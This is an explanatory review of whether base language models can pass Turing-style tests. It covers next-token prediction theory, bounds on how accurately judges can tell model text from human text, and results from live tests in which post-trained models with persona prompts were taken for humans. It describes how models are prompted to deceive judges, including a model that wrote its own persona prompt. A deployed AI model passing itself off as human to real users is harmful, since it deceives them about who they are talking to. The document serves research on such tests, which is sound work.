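# Can base language models pass as human? The evidence from Turing-style tests

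## Base models, post-training and the forms of the Turing test

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT start out as base models, which their developers then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with unseen partners and tries to work out whether each is a person or a machine. Models with the further training have passed versions of this test since 2025. Whether a base model could pass depends a good deal on what counts as a base model, a test and a pass.

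### Predicting text and answering people

Language models work on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the words "She put the kettle", a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It might assign 90% to "on", a few per cent to "down" and almost nothing to "purple". The program running the model then draws one token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process on the longer text until it is stopped.

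The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers feed the model a very large collection of documents and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that came next. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, defines the aim as maximising the probability of the next token given the context before it. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, that means raising the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t. The sum contains no term for a user or a question. Pretraining treats a chat log between two people like any other document, so the model learns to predict both people's lines.

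Post-training is any training after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early and influential recipe, which the company used to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Hired labelers first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The labelers then ranked several outputs for the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The procedure took less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, yet the labelers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

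Post-training is such a small addition that it can hardly teach a model much about the world. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes an influential view that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining, while post-training mainly teaches it the format and style of a response. Post-training can still have a very large effect on test scores. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which poses questions in literary and linguistic analysis, human graders gave the base version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 2.7% of the available marks and the post-trained version 40.5% on the same 222 questions. The two versions had different prompts and output limits, so part of the gap may reflect how hard it is to get a base model to answer a question at all.

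A change of "format and style" matters a lot for imitation, because these are much of what a judge has to go on. The change may also make the imitation worse, as Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) claim in the title of their paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*.

### One greeting, two kinds of reply

Suppose a judge opens with "hi, how's your day going?" A base model treats this as the first line of a document and continues it with plausible text. It might write "pretty good, just got off work, you?" and then go on to write the judge's next line, an answer to that, and so on. It might instead continue the greeting as the start of a short story or a worksheet of phrases for people learning English. A post-trained model would more likely reply with something like "I'm doing well, thanks for asking! What can I help you with today?" and stop there, because it was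 trained to end its turn.

The base model's first few words are more convincing than the post-trained model's, but it goes on to write the judge's side of the conversation too, which would reveal to the judge that it is a machine. Each kind of model therefore needs different help before it can sit a test. A post-trained model gets a persona prompt, meaning instructions about what kind of person to play. A base model gets a transcript prompt, which is text laid out as the start of a human conversation, along with software that cuts the output off after one turn.

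Published comparisons also show that base models tend to continue a text, while post-trained models tend to respond to it. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI gave the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a 6-year-old. GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were text from a web page, whereas InstructGPT gave a short, child-level explanation of people going to the Moon and taking pictures. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of existing texts from many genres. The base models continued the texts. The post-trained models tended to treat them as problems to solve, answering questions in them or summarising and rating them, until the researchers added an instruction to continue in the same style.

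Base models can also be mismatched with a chat format. Chat software wraps each message in special marker tokens that a model learns to read during post-training. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) got gibberish from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, when it used this format, and had to switch to plain text for a usable comparison. Anyone who tests a base model through an interface built for assistants risks mistaking this fault for a failure to seem human.

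### Turing's game and the tests that descend from it

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, so that their voices can't be heard, and must say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man plays the woman's part, which brings the game closer to its present form of person against machine. Researchers still use Turing's word "witness" for the person or machine being questioned. The judge is the person or program that decides which witness, or which text, is human.

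In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This figure is often mistaken for his criterion. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that it was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of his definition of success. A machine that fooled the judge in 30% of games would fulfil the prediction but lose the other 70%.

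The three-party test is the modern test closest to the game. A judge questions one human and one machine, then picks which is the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it on a split screen that looked like a messaging application. The judge wrote first in both conversations and had five minutes, while the human and the machine each tried to convince the judge that they were the human. The main measure is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine over the real person. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%. The experiment's software presented the conversation to each language model as messages between a user and an assistant, a format that suits post-trained models. A base model would have needed a different set-up.

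In a two-party test the judge questions a single witness and says whether it is human. Turing also mentioned this form, noting that examiners use the game "with the player B omitted" to find out whether a student has really understood something. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports a well-known recent example. The machine's task is easier in this form because the judge can compare it only with an idea of how people write. The result also depends on the judge's habits, since a judge who calls every witness human will pass every machine, while a suspicious one will mistake many people for machines. A score of 50% therefore has no fixed meaning, and readers need to know how real humans scored with the same judges. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a study in which judges took GPT-4 with its best prompt for a human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for the human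 witnesses.

Both of these are live tests, because the judge chooses what to ask. In a read-only test, the judge only reads finished text, either a whole conversation or a single passage. In *A moral Turing test*, for example, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but stayed below 75% accuracy. Researchers now use the name even more broadly. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) covers conversation, image captioning, word association and three vision tasks, with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges.

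These forms require different abilities from a base model. A single-passage test suits it well because continuing a document for a page is nearly the task it learned in pretraining. In a live test, the model must also respond to whatever the judge types, keep its facts about itself consistent between messages, and avoid writing the judge's side of the conversation. Single-passage tests do not measure these abilities. Passing a live test does not guarantee that the model's finished texts would pass as human either, since readers can study a text for as long as they like, and a program can compare thousands of texts for regularities that no one would notice in a five-minute chat.

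Results also differ between the two live forms. Jones and Bergen recount that judges in a two-party test mistook GPT-4, given a persona prompt, for a human 54% of the time, while judges in three-party tests of older language models identified the machine in more than 90% of games. The models and prompts differed, so the format cannot explain the whole difference. Still, the gap is reason enough not to use a two-party score to predict a three-party one.

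### What counts as a pass

A machine passes a three-party test if its win rate is not reliably below 50% and the judges in that test can identify a weak control program. The control is needed because the first condition only requires failing to find a difference. Judges who were bored, confused or clicking at random would also produce a win rate near 50%, so any program would pass.

Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows a short list of hand-written rules. ELIZA won 31 of its 133 five-minute games (23%), far below the 50% expected if the judges had chosen at random. The judges were evidently paying attention, so a score near 50% for another witness in the same experiment is evidence that they had trouble telling it from a human. But catching ELIZA shows only that the judges could spot crude flaws. The experiment's second baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4o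 with minimal instructions, is a stronger check because it is much more fluent, and it won only 21% of its games.

Whether a test shows that judges can "reliably" identify a machine depends on the number of games. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finnish, where judges were right about as often as they were wrong: 36 games ended with 17 correct verdicts, 16 incorrect ones and 3 undecided. But a machine that judges detect most of the time could also pass a study this small. If all 36 games ended in a verdict, the machine could win as few as 13, or 36%, and the usual one-sided test at the 5% level would not distinguish its record from guessing. Over 140 games, guessing would produce a win rate that low less than once in a thousand experiments.

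### Why the label "base" is unreliable

Strictly, a base model has had only pretraining, and *Position* uses the term that way. Many papers do not. For example, Wellyanto and colleagues, describing research on digital copies of individual people, write of "a base LLM given no individual data". Here "base" means that the model did not get the treatment under study, and it may well be a fully post-trained assistant. A literature search for tests of "base" models will turn up many models of this kind.

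Product names can also obscure whether a model is a base model or a tuned one. OpenAI's tuned InstructGPT models had been in beta on its API for more than a year when they became the default there in January 2022, so "GPT-3" in a paper from that period can mean either kind. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* lists both davinci, a base model, and davinci-instruct-beta, a tuned one, among the older models due for retirement. The base model davinci-002 also has nearly the same name as text-davinci-002, which is not a base model. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes davinci-002 as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models, "not trained with instruction following". Milička and colleagues warn of a similar problem with GPT-3.5-turbo, which continues text like a base model in completion mode even though it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

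A post-trained model can also have a name that sounds like a base model's. Llama-3.1-405B, one of the winners of the three-party test, exists in both versions. Jones and Bergen (2025) call it LLaMa-3.1-405B in the abstract of their preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and that name fits either version. They probably used the post-trained one, since the model received written instructions on how to behave and received the conversation as messages between a user and an assistant.

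Even a model that meets the strict definition may have picked up an assistant's manner, because pretraining data come largely from the web, which now contains a great deal of chatbot output. Milička and colleagues compare davinci-002, whose training data end in September 2021, to "pre-nuclear steel", the uncontaminated metal made before atomic testing. They write that training on the output of other language models cannot be ruled out for the newer Llama and Mistral base models. Davinci-002 is scheduled to shut down on 28 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

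Some developers now deliberately include assistant-style text in pretraining. *FineInstructions* (2026) rewrote ordinary documents as pairs of instructions and answers, with about 300 billion tokens in the larger of its two sets, and pretrained models on them. *It's All Training* (2026) goes further by building instruction following and answer formats into a synthetic pretraining corpus, so that the model doesn't need a second stage to learn them. Two comparison models with the same design, pretrained on web text and Wikipedia, could not produce valid multiple-choice answers until after post-training. Before post-training, all of these are base models, but they could reply very differently to "hi, how's your day going?" A result for a base model trained on assistant-style text may therefore be poor evidence about a model that learned from text people wrote for each other.

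The models that passed Turing tests in 2025 and 2026 were post-trained. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled live test of a modern base model, so it is still unknown whether one could pass. Most of the evidence either way is indirect.

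## The theoretical case that next-token prediction produces human-sounding text

Since there is no live test to go on, the main reason to expect a base model to pass is that pretraining rewards it for predicting what people write next. A short proof shows that a model that did this perfectly would also generate text the way people write. The implications for a real model, whose predictions are only roughly right, are much harder to work out.

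### From prediction to imitation

Developers track pretraining with the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, this loss is the average, over every token in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Measured in nats, the loss is about 0.1 for a token the model gave a 90% probability and about 4.6 for one it gave 1%.

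The loss cannot fall to zero, because people are not fully predictable. Suppose that people follow "She put the kettle" with "on" 90% of the time and "down" 10% of the time. A model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.325 nats at this point in the text, and no other probabilities do better. A model with 85% and 15% has a loss of 0.336. The difference of 0.011 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between people and the model, and in general:

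cross-entropy loss = entropy of human text + KL(human ‖ model)

KL(human ‖ model) = Σ human(x) log [human(x) / model(x)]

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Training doesn't affect the entropy, which depends only on how people write, so whenever training lowers the loss, it does so by lowering the divergence.

The same holds for whole documents. A document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the divergence over n tokens is n times the average divergence per token. Cao and Vempala (2025) state this as a comparison in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*: if one model has a lower loss per token than another, its divergence over n-token documents is lower by n times the difference.

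If the divergence were zero, the model would produce every possible text exactly as often as people do. A text would then carry no information about whether a person or the model wrote it, so even a judge with unlimited skill and computing power could only guess. The model's win rate in a three-party test would be 50%. This assumes that the software samples tokens from the model's original probabilities, but many common sampling settings change them.

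Since no real model gets to zero, Cao and Vempala asked what a developer can guarantee by minimising the loss as far as a model's size allows. In place of a judge they used a "distinguisher", a program that examines k consecutive tokens and the text before them and outputs yes or no. They proved that minimising next-token loss can yield a model whose output no distinguisher below a chosen size can separate from the training text by more than a chosen margin. The proof works because a successful distinguisher can be used to improve the model. If a distinguisher separates the two by a margin of α, making the passages it flags less likely lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token. So once a slightly larger model can no longer achieve a noticeably lower loss, no such distinguisher exists.

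The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's chatbots, and it assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for a given model size. The model's size grows only polynomially with k, but the bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially. The result helps explain how predicting one token at a time can produce coherent passages, but it does not guarantee that any existing model would convince a judge that it is human.

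### One speaker at a time

A model trained on everyone's writing might be expected to sound like a bland average of everyone. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model instead as a mixture of speakers. They write the probability of the next message in a conversation as:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

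Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next message, and z is the writer's state, such as their mood, beliefs and goals. p(z | c) is the probability that the writer is in state z, given the conversation, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that a writer in that state would write u. The integral adds up the product of the two over all possible states. Drawing a message from this mixture is equivalent to picking a writer who fits the conversation and then picking something that writer might say.

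After "hi, how's your day going?" the person replying could be almost anyone, so the replies vary widely. Suppose the model produces "long, just got off a night shift". That message is now part of c, which makes nurses and security guards more likely speakers and schoolchildren much less likely, so the model's next message should fit a tired adult.

Training documents carry no labels for z. The idea that a model could infer z anyway comes partly from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), which argues that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the agent likely to have written the text so far, and that these inferences can shape what it writes next. Andreas conceded that the models of the time did this unreliably. Kang and colleagues build on the idea and argue that, with representative data and complete training, a base model's messages would approach the distribution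 of human messages.

On this account, only the conversation determines who the speaker is. A base model asked where it grew up in two separate runs may name two different towns. Kang and colleagues do not count this as an error, because a short description fits many people. They advise keeping every new fact in the context, and they note that a long life story placed before the conversation can narrow down the speaker further. Post-training, by contrast, makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the conversation, so an assistant has the same voice whoever it is talking to. Kang and colleagues' measurements on five collections of conversations mostly favour base models, though a statistical match to human messages doesn't show that a model would convince a judge.

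### What a small gap is worth to a judge

Consider a judge who reads the messages of one witness, which is equally likely to be a person or a model. The best strategy is to answer "human" whenever a person was more likely than the model to have written those messages. A judge who did this perfectly would have an accuracy of:

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference, over all yes-or-no features of a text, between the probability that human text has the feature and the probability that the model's text does. If 30% of human conversations contain a typing error and 10% of the model's do, TV is at least 0.2. A judge who answered "human" on seeing an error and "machine" otherwise would be right 60% of the time.

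Calculating TV exactly would require the probability of every possible conversation. Two inequalities limit it using only the divergence:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

The first is Pinsker's inequality, which Koolen (2020) examines in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*. The second is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. In *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, Canonne (2022) argues that the second is more useful because its limit stays below 1 at any finite divergence, whereas Pinsker's reaches 1 at 2 nats and gives no information from there on. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's limit is tighter up to about 1.594 nats, and the Bretagnolle–Huber limit is tighter beyond that.

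Suppose a base model diverges from people by 0.01 nats per token, about the difference between 90% and 85% in the kettle example. Over eight tokens, the divergence is 0.08 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits TV to 0.2, so no judge can be right more than 60% of the time. Over 200 tokens, a few short paragraphs, the divergence is 2 nats. The second inequality then limits TV to 0.93, and the upper limit on accuracy rises to about 96.5%.

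| Tokens from the witness | Highest possible accuracy at 0.01 nats per token | Highest possible accuracy at 0.001 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 53% |
| 50 | 75% | 58% |
| 200 | 96.5% | 66% |

A model that passes as human for one reply may therefore be detected by the end of a conversation. In a three-party test, the upper limit on the judge's accuracy is at least as high, because the judge can also compare the model's messages with a real person's.

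How close a judge can get to the ceiling depends on how the model differs from people. A model might match people perfectly except for a 1% chance of producing gibberish at each token. Its divergence would be 0.01 nats per token. It would have an 87% chance of producing some gibberish within 200 tokens, and a judge who looked for gibberish would be right about 93% of the time, close to the ceiling. Another model might differ only in 200 separate choices like the one between "on" and "down", picking the more common word 85% of the time where people pick it 90% of the time. The divergence would be about the same. A program built to count those choices would be right about 86% of the time, but a person reading the conversation would probably notice nothing.

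Even a model with a large divergence can be hard for a judge to detect. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity. The inequalities then don't rule out a judge who is right every time, but a human judge could easily fail to notice the missing letter in a five-minute chat.

Judges can also notice a real difference between a model and a person but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Kang and colleagues discuss a test in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. If its messages had been indistinguishable from people's, the figure would have been about 50%. They infer that the judges were telling the two apart quite well but mislabeling them. A model could get such a score by always giving the reply that judges find most human, while real people's replies are sometimes unconvincing.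 Matching people exactly is therefore harder than fooling judges, and would produce a lower win rate.

### How large the gap is

Nobody knows the entropy of human conversation, so a model's loss isn't enough to calculate its divergence. But comparing two models' losses on the same text gives a minimum for the worse model's divergence. If a newer model's loss is 0.05 nats per token lower, the older model's divergence is at least 0.05 nats per token.

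*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a much more recent model. Taken at face value, these figures imply that GPT-4's divergence on the test text was at least 0.15 nats per token, fifteen times the figure in the worked example. At 0.15 nats, the inequalities would not rule out a judge who was right 89% of the time after only eight tokens.

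The loss has recently been falling much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also shows the loss falling over time. Kaplan notes that the measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later.

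There is some dispute about what happened in 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training. The post also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. It expresses doubt about this, but notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. An uncorrected change would also distort the comparison with GPT-4. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw offers a more mundane explanation for the break: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the recent rate of improvement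 may not last.

A bigger difficulty for the question of passing as human is that OpenAI measured all this on its own code, because predicting the next line of a program is a different task from predicting what a stranger will say about their weekend. *Paloma* (Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 585 kinds of text, from a newspaper's website to a Reddit forum on depression, to avoid assuming that perplexity on one kind carries over to others.

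Ivanov provides some evidence that base models that are better at predicting one kind of text are often better at predicting others. The study measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight base models, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. Perplexities on the three mixtures correlated strongly, though the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. OpenAI's newer base models have therefore probably become better at predicting ordinary prose as well as code. The correlation does not show how much better, or how far they still are from the way people chat.

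### What a lower average loss can hide

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the document's real earlier text, even if it predicted that text badly. As a witness, it continues from its own earlier messages. One odd reply creates a context that no person would have produced and that training has poorly prepared the model for, so the next reply may be odder. The inequalities already allow for this because they apply to whole conversations, but it is one way a small gap per token can become obvious to a human judge. Cao and Vempala's guarantee does not weaken as documents get longer, but it covers only the next k tokens after a genuine passage, not after the model's own output. Kang and colleagues find that base models sometimes give replies that do not belong in the conversation, and may lose track of the speaker's intentions over a long one.

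A more serious problem for the argument is that the judge chooses the questions. Loss is an average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs in the text. Suppose a model matches people everywhere except in one context in a thousand, where its divergence is 2 nats per token. This adds only 0.002 nats to the average. But if a judge always steered the conversation into that context, the divergence would be the full 2 nats, and the ceiling on the judge's accuracy would be 96.5% after a single token. Kang and colleagues note that most dialogue in the training data is either short or asynchronous, with people replying in their own time, so live questioning may well be rare there.

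A question that a model can't answer helps the judge only if a person could answer it. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A person can write such a sentence by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, which is infeasible if the number is large enough. A human witness in a chat couldn't factor a number that large either, so the model's failure wouldn't distinguish it from a person. Questions that people answer easily but seldom write about are more likely to expose the model.

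Even a model that matched its training text perfectly would sound like the wrong people. Those who write most on the web contribute most to that text, while the human in the other chat may be a student or a paid volunteer typing in a hurry. Recent training data also includes text written by chatbots. A good transcript prompt can make the model write more like the right sort of person, but it is less effective at suppressing knowledge that person would lack. Kang and colleagues report that models trained on Wikipedia and books struggle to behave like someone who has never learned what those sources contain. Base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them, so a judge who asks several obscure questions might identify the model by its correct answers.

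## Live tests with human judges

The theory cannot predict how a base model would do against a judge who chooses the questions. Live tests could measure this, but existing ones give only indirect evidence because the models that passed were post-trained.

### The three-party test

The strongest passes come from Jones and Bergen. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. This produced 1,023 usable games of up to five minutes, typically with 8 messages. The software delayed each of the machine's messages according to its length, so judges couldn't identify the machine by its speed.

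Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B with two prompts each. In the shorter prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also gave it the rules of the game, recent news, and facts that the human players would know, such as the pay for the Prolific study or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added instructions to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose these two models and this persona because these had done best in an exploratory study of seven models and five prompts.

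| Witness | Win rate with student judges | Win rate with Prolific judges | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in nearly three out of four games, and its win rate was significantly above 50% with both students and Prolific participants. Llama passed less convincingly. It won more than half of its games in the Prolific study but only 49 of 108 with students. A sample of 108 games is too small to distinguish a win rate of 45% from one of 50% or 37%.

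Without the persona, students picked each model as the human significantly less than 50% of the time. Prolific workers also picked each model less than half the time, but by a margin small enough to be chance. The students were better at catching all six witnesses, perhaps because they had more in common with the human in the other chat. Jones and Bergen suggest that a student could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus.

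### Which Llama passed

According to the study's methods, the version of Llama-3.1-405B tested was "Meta-Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct-Turbo", where "Instruct" means post-trained. Even the model with openly available weights that passed was therefore an assistant playing a part. The study did not test the base version, so it offers no direct comparison between the two.

The same is true of the longer games that Jones and Bergen ran later to see whether more time would help the judges. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen replaced it with GPT-5 (gpt-5-chat-latest). They recruited 205 Prolific workers and made every game last the full 15 minutes, which raised the typical conversation to 22 messages. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games and Llama won 56% of 151. ELIZA won only 17% of 95, so the judges were still paying attention.

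In the five-minute games, judges were more accurate against Llama when games ran longer, which gave some reason to expect it to do worse in the replication. Its win rate with Prolific judges did fall, from 65% to 56%, but with about 150 games in each study, the drop could be due to chance. The replication had no student judges, who had been harder to fool. It also had no witness without a persona, so it can't show whether an assistant's ordinary manner becomes easier to spot in longer conversations.

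### Two-party tests and *Human or Not?*

Jones and Bergen had earlier tested older models in the two-party form of the test, and the results depended just as heavily on the prompt. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took GPT-4 for a human in 50% of games with its best prompt and 6% with its worst. They took GPT-3.5 for a human in 20% of games with its best prompt, slightly less often than ELIZA.

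*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* adapted the winning prompt and gave it to two post-trained models, GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) and GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0125). The prompt described a young person who was very concise, used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and GPT-3.5 50% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA. The prompt, a newer version of the model and different judges may all have contributed to the rise in GPT-3.5's score from 20% to 50%.

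By far the largest live test was an online game run by the Israeli company AI21 Labs. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in a month. Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, then guessed which it was. Players were right 73% of the time when their partner was a person and 60% of the time when it was a bot. They therefore judged bots to be human 40% of the time, well short of the 73% for actual people.

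*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* points out that the scoring also has a weakness. Players had no fixed role as judge or witness, so they spent part of their two minutes trying to show they were human instead of questioning their partner.

*Human or Not?* is the only test in this group in which a base model might have played. AI21 Labs says the bots were based on leading models "such as Jurassic-2 and GPT-4", the first of which is its own. The technology news site The Decoder also lists Anthropic's Claude and some unnamed models. It is unclear whether Jurassic-2 played as a base model or a tuned one. The company prompted its models to behave like humans, which weakly suggests a tuned version, because this is easier with a model trained to follow instructions. Even if a base version did play, the 60% figure pools the results of all the bots, so it does not show how well any single model did.

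### The test that nearly every judge won

GPT-4-Turbo, another post-trained model from OpenAI, did far worse in a test at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports 37 three-party games with no time limit, in which judges identified the machine 36 times. With so few games, its true win rate could be as high as about 14%, still well short of a pass. Human impostors did much better in 37 games of Turing's original man-and-woman version, where judges were right only 16 times.

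Temtsin and colleagues think their results differ from those of earlier studies because those studies' five-minute limit gave judges too little time. Their own data give this explanation little support, since the length of a game had no measurable effect on whether the judge was right. The average game against the machine lasted about 14 minutes, and Jones and Bergen's models have since passed in 15-minute games.

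The prompt is a more likely cause. It told GPT-4-Turbo to act as a student at the university and make frequent grammatical errors, but also to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences" and rarely ask questions back. Few students chat like that. The prompts that worked for Jones and Bergen called for slang, and they found them by trying many alternatives. GPT-4-Turbo is also older than GPT-4.5, but only a test of both models on the same prompt could show how much of the gap this explains.

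### A persona written by the model

A more recent OpenAI model, which *Cultural Competence in Context* calls ChatGPT 5.2, passed the small Finnish test of 2026. The judge typed a question, and the software showed an answer from another participant next to one from the model. Judges could ask as many questions as they liked and usually asked about five. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

Unlike in a normal chat, the software gave the model the approximate length of the human's answer and instructed it to match that length. Assistants often write answers that are too long, so this may have removed a useful clue for the judges.

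The model wrote the persona prompt itself. The researchers described the experiment and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model answer credibly. The prompt it wrote called for short replies, unfinished sentences, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency, and warned against lists and "continual friendly validation". In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen had expressed doubt about whether models can "figure out what it would take to appear human-like". This model evidently could, at least when asked to think about the problem beforehand. The study had no condition without the persona, so it doesn't show how much the prompt helped.

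### Imitating one particular person

In a harder version of the game, a machine imitates someone the judge knows. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using written instructions and a search through ten years of the author's messages. The judges, who were the author's friends and colleagues, chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed with a friend imitating the author, the judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

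The paper also describes two earlier projects that compared prompting with fine-tuning, which here means further training on messages from the person being imitated. In one, judges who knew the person found the fine-tuned models more convincing than the prompted ones. In the other, fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while systems that looked up old messages captured the person's opinions better.

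These comparisons offer some support for the idea behind using a base model, because training on real messages between people seems to teach a casual style that instructions don't fully supply. But a fine-tuned model has had extra training on exactly the kind of chat it must produce, while a base model has had only the chats that happened to be in its pretraining data.

### A "base" model that was post-trained

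One published table, in *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026), appears to report the missing live comparison that includes a base model. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque wanted to train chatbots to seem more human. They used an AI judge to compare human and machine conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment, then condensed the judge's reasons into 16 traits, such as brief, casual replies and small typing errors. They generated practice dialogues, scored them on these traits, and trained several models to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

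To test the result, they asked 69 people to play a doctor and chat with two simulated patients side by side, then choose the one that seemed more human. The three models in the test scored as follows:

| Model, as labelled in the paper | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (HAL) | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (Base) | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% |

The model in the middle row is an ordinary post-trained assistant from Alibaba, though readers could easily mistake it for a base model that beat a commercial assistant. Hasan and colleagues use "base" to mean the model before their own training. They state that all the models they trained were "simple instruction-tuned models", and they also use the phrase "instruction-tuned base models".

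The win rates also mean something different from those in a Turing test. No human took part as a witness, so 54% means only that the model did slightly better than the other chatbots. The scoring also gave partial credit, with a model earning 0.75 of a win when a judge thought it was "likely" the more human one. The experiment does show that a modest amount of training away from the usual assistant manner can make a post-trained model seem more human. It provides little evidence about whether a model that never had that manner would seem more human still.

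### No live test of a base model

None of these experiments is known to have included a base model, although the idea of entering one in a Turing test goes back at least to 2024.

| Test | Form | Language models | Was any a base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | Three-party | GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | No |
| Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | Three-party | GPT-5 (chat version), Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | No |
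| *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* | Two-party | GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo | No |
| Jannai and colleagues | Two-party | Jurassic-2, GPT-4, Claude and others | Unclear |
| Temtsin and colleagues | Three-party | GPT-4-Turbo | No |
| *Cultural Competence in Context* | Three-party | ChatGPT 5.2 | No |
| Hasan and colleagues | Two chatbots, no human witness | Qwen2.5-14B, GPT-4o-mini | No, despite the label |

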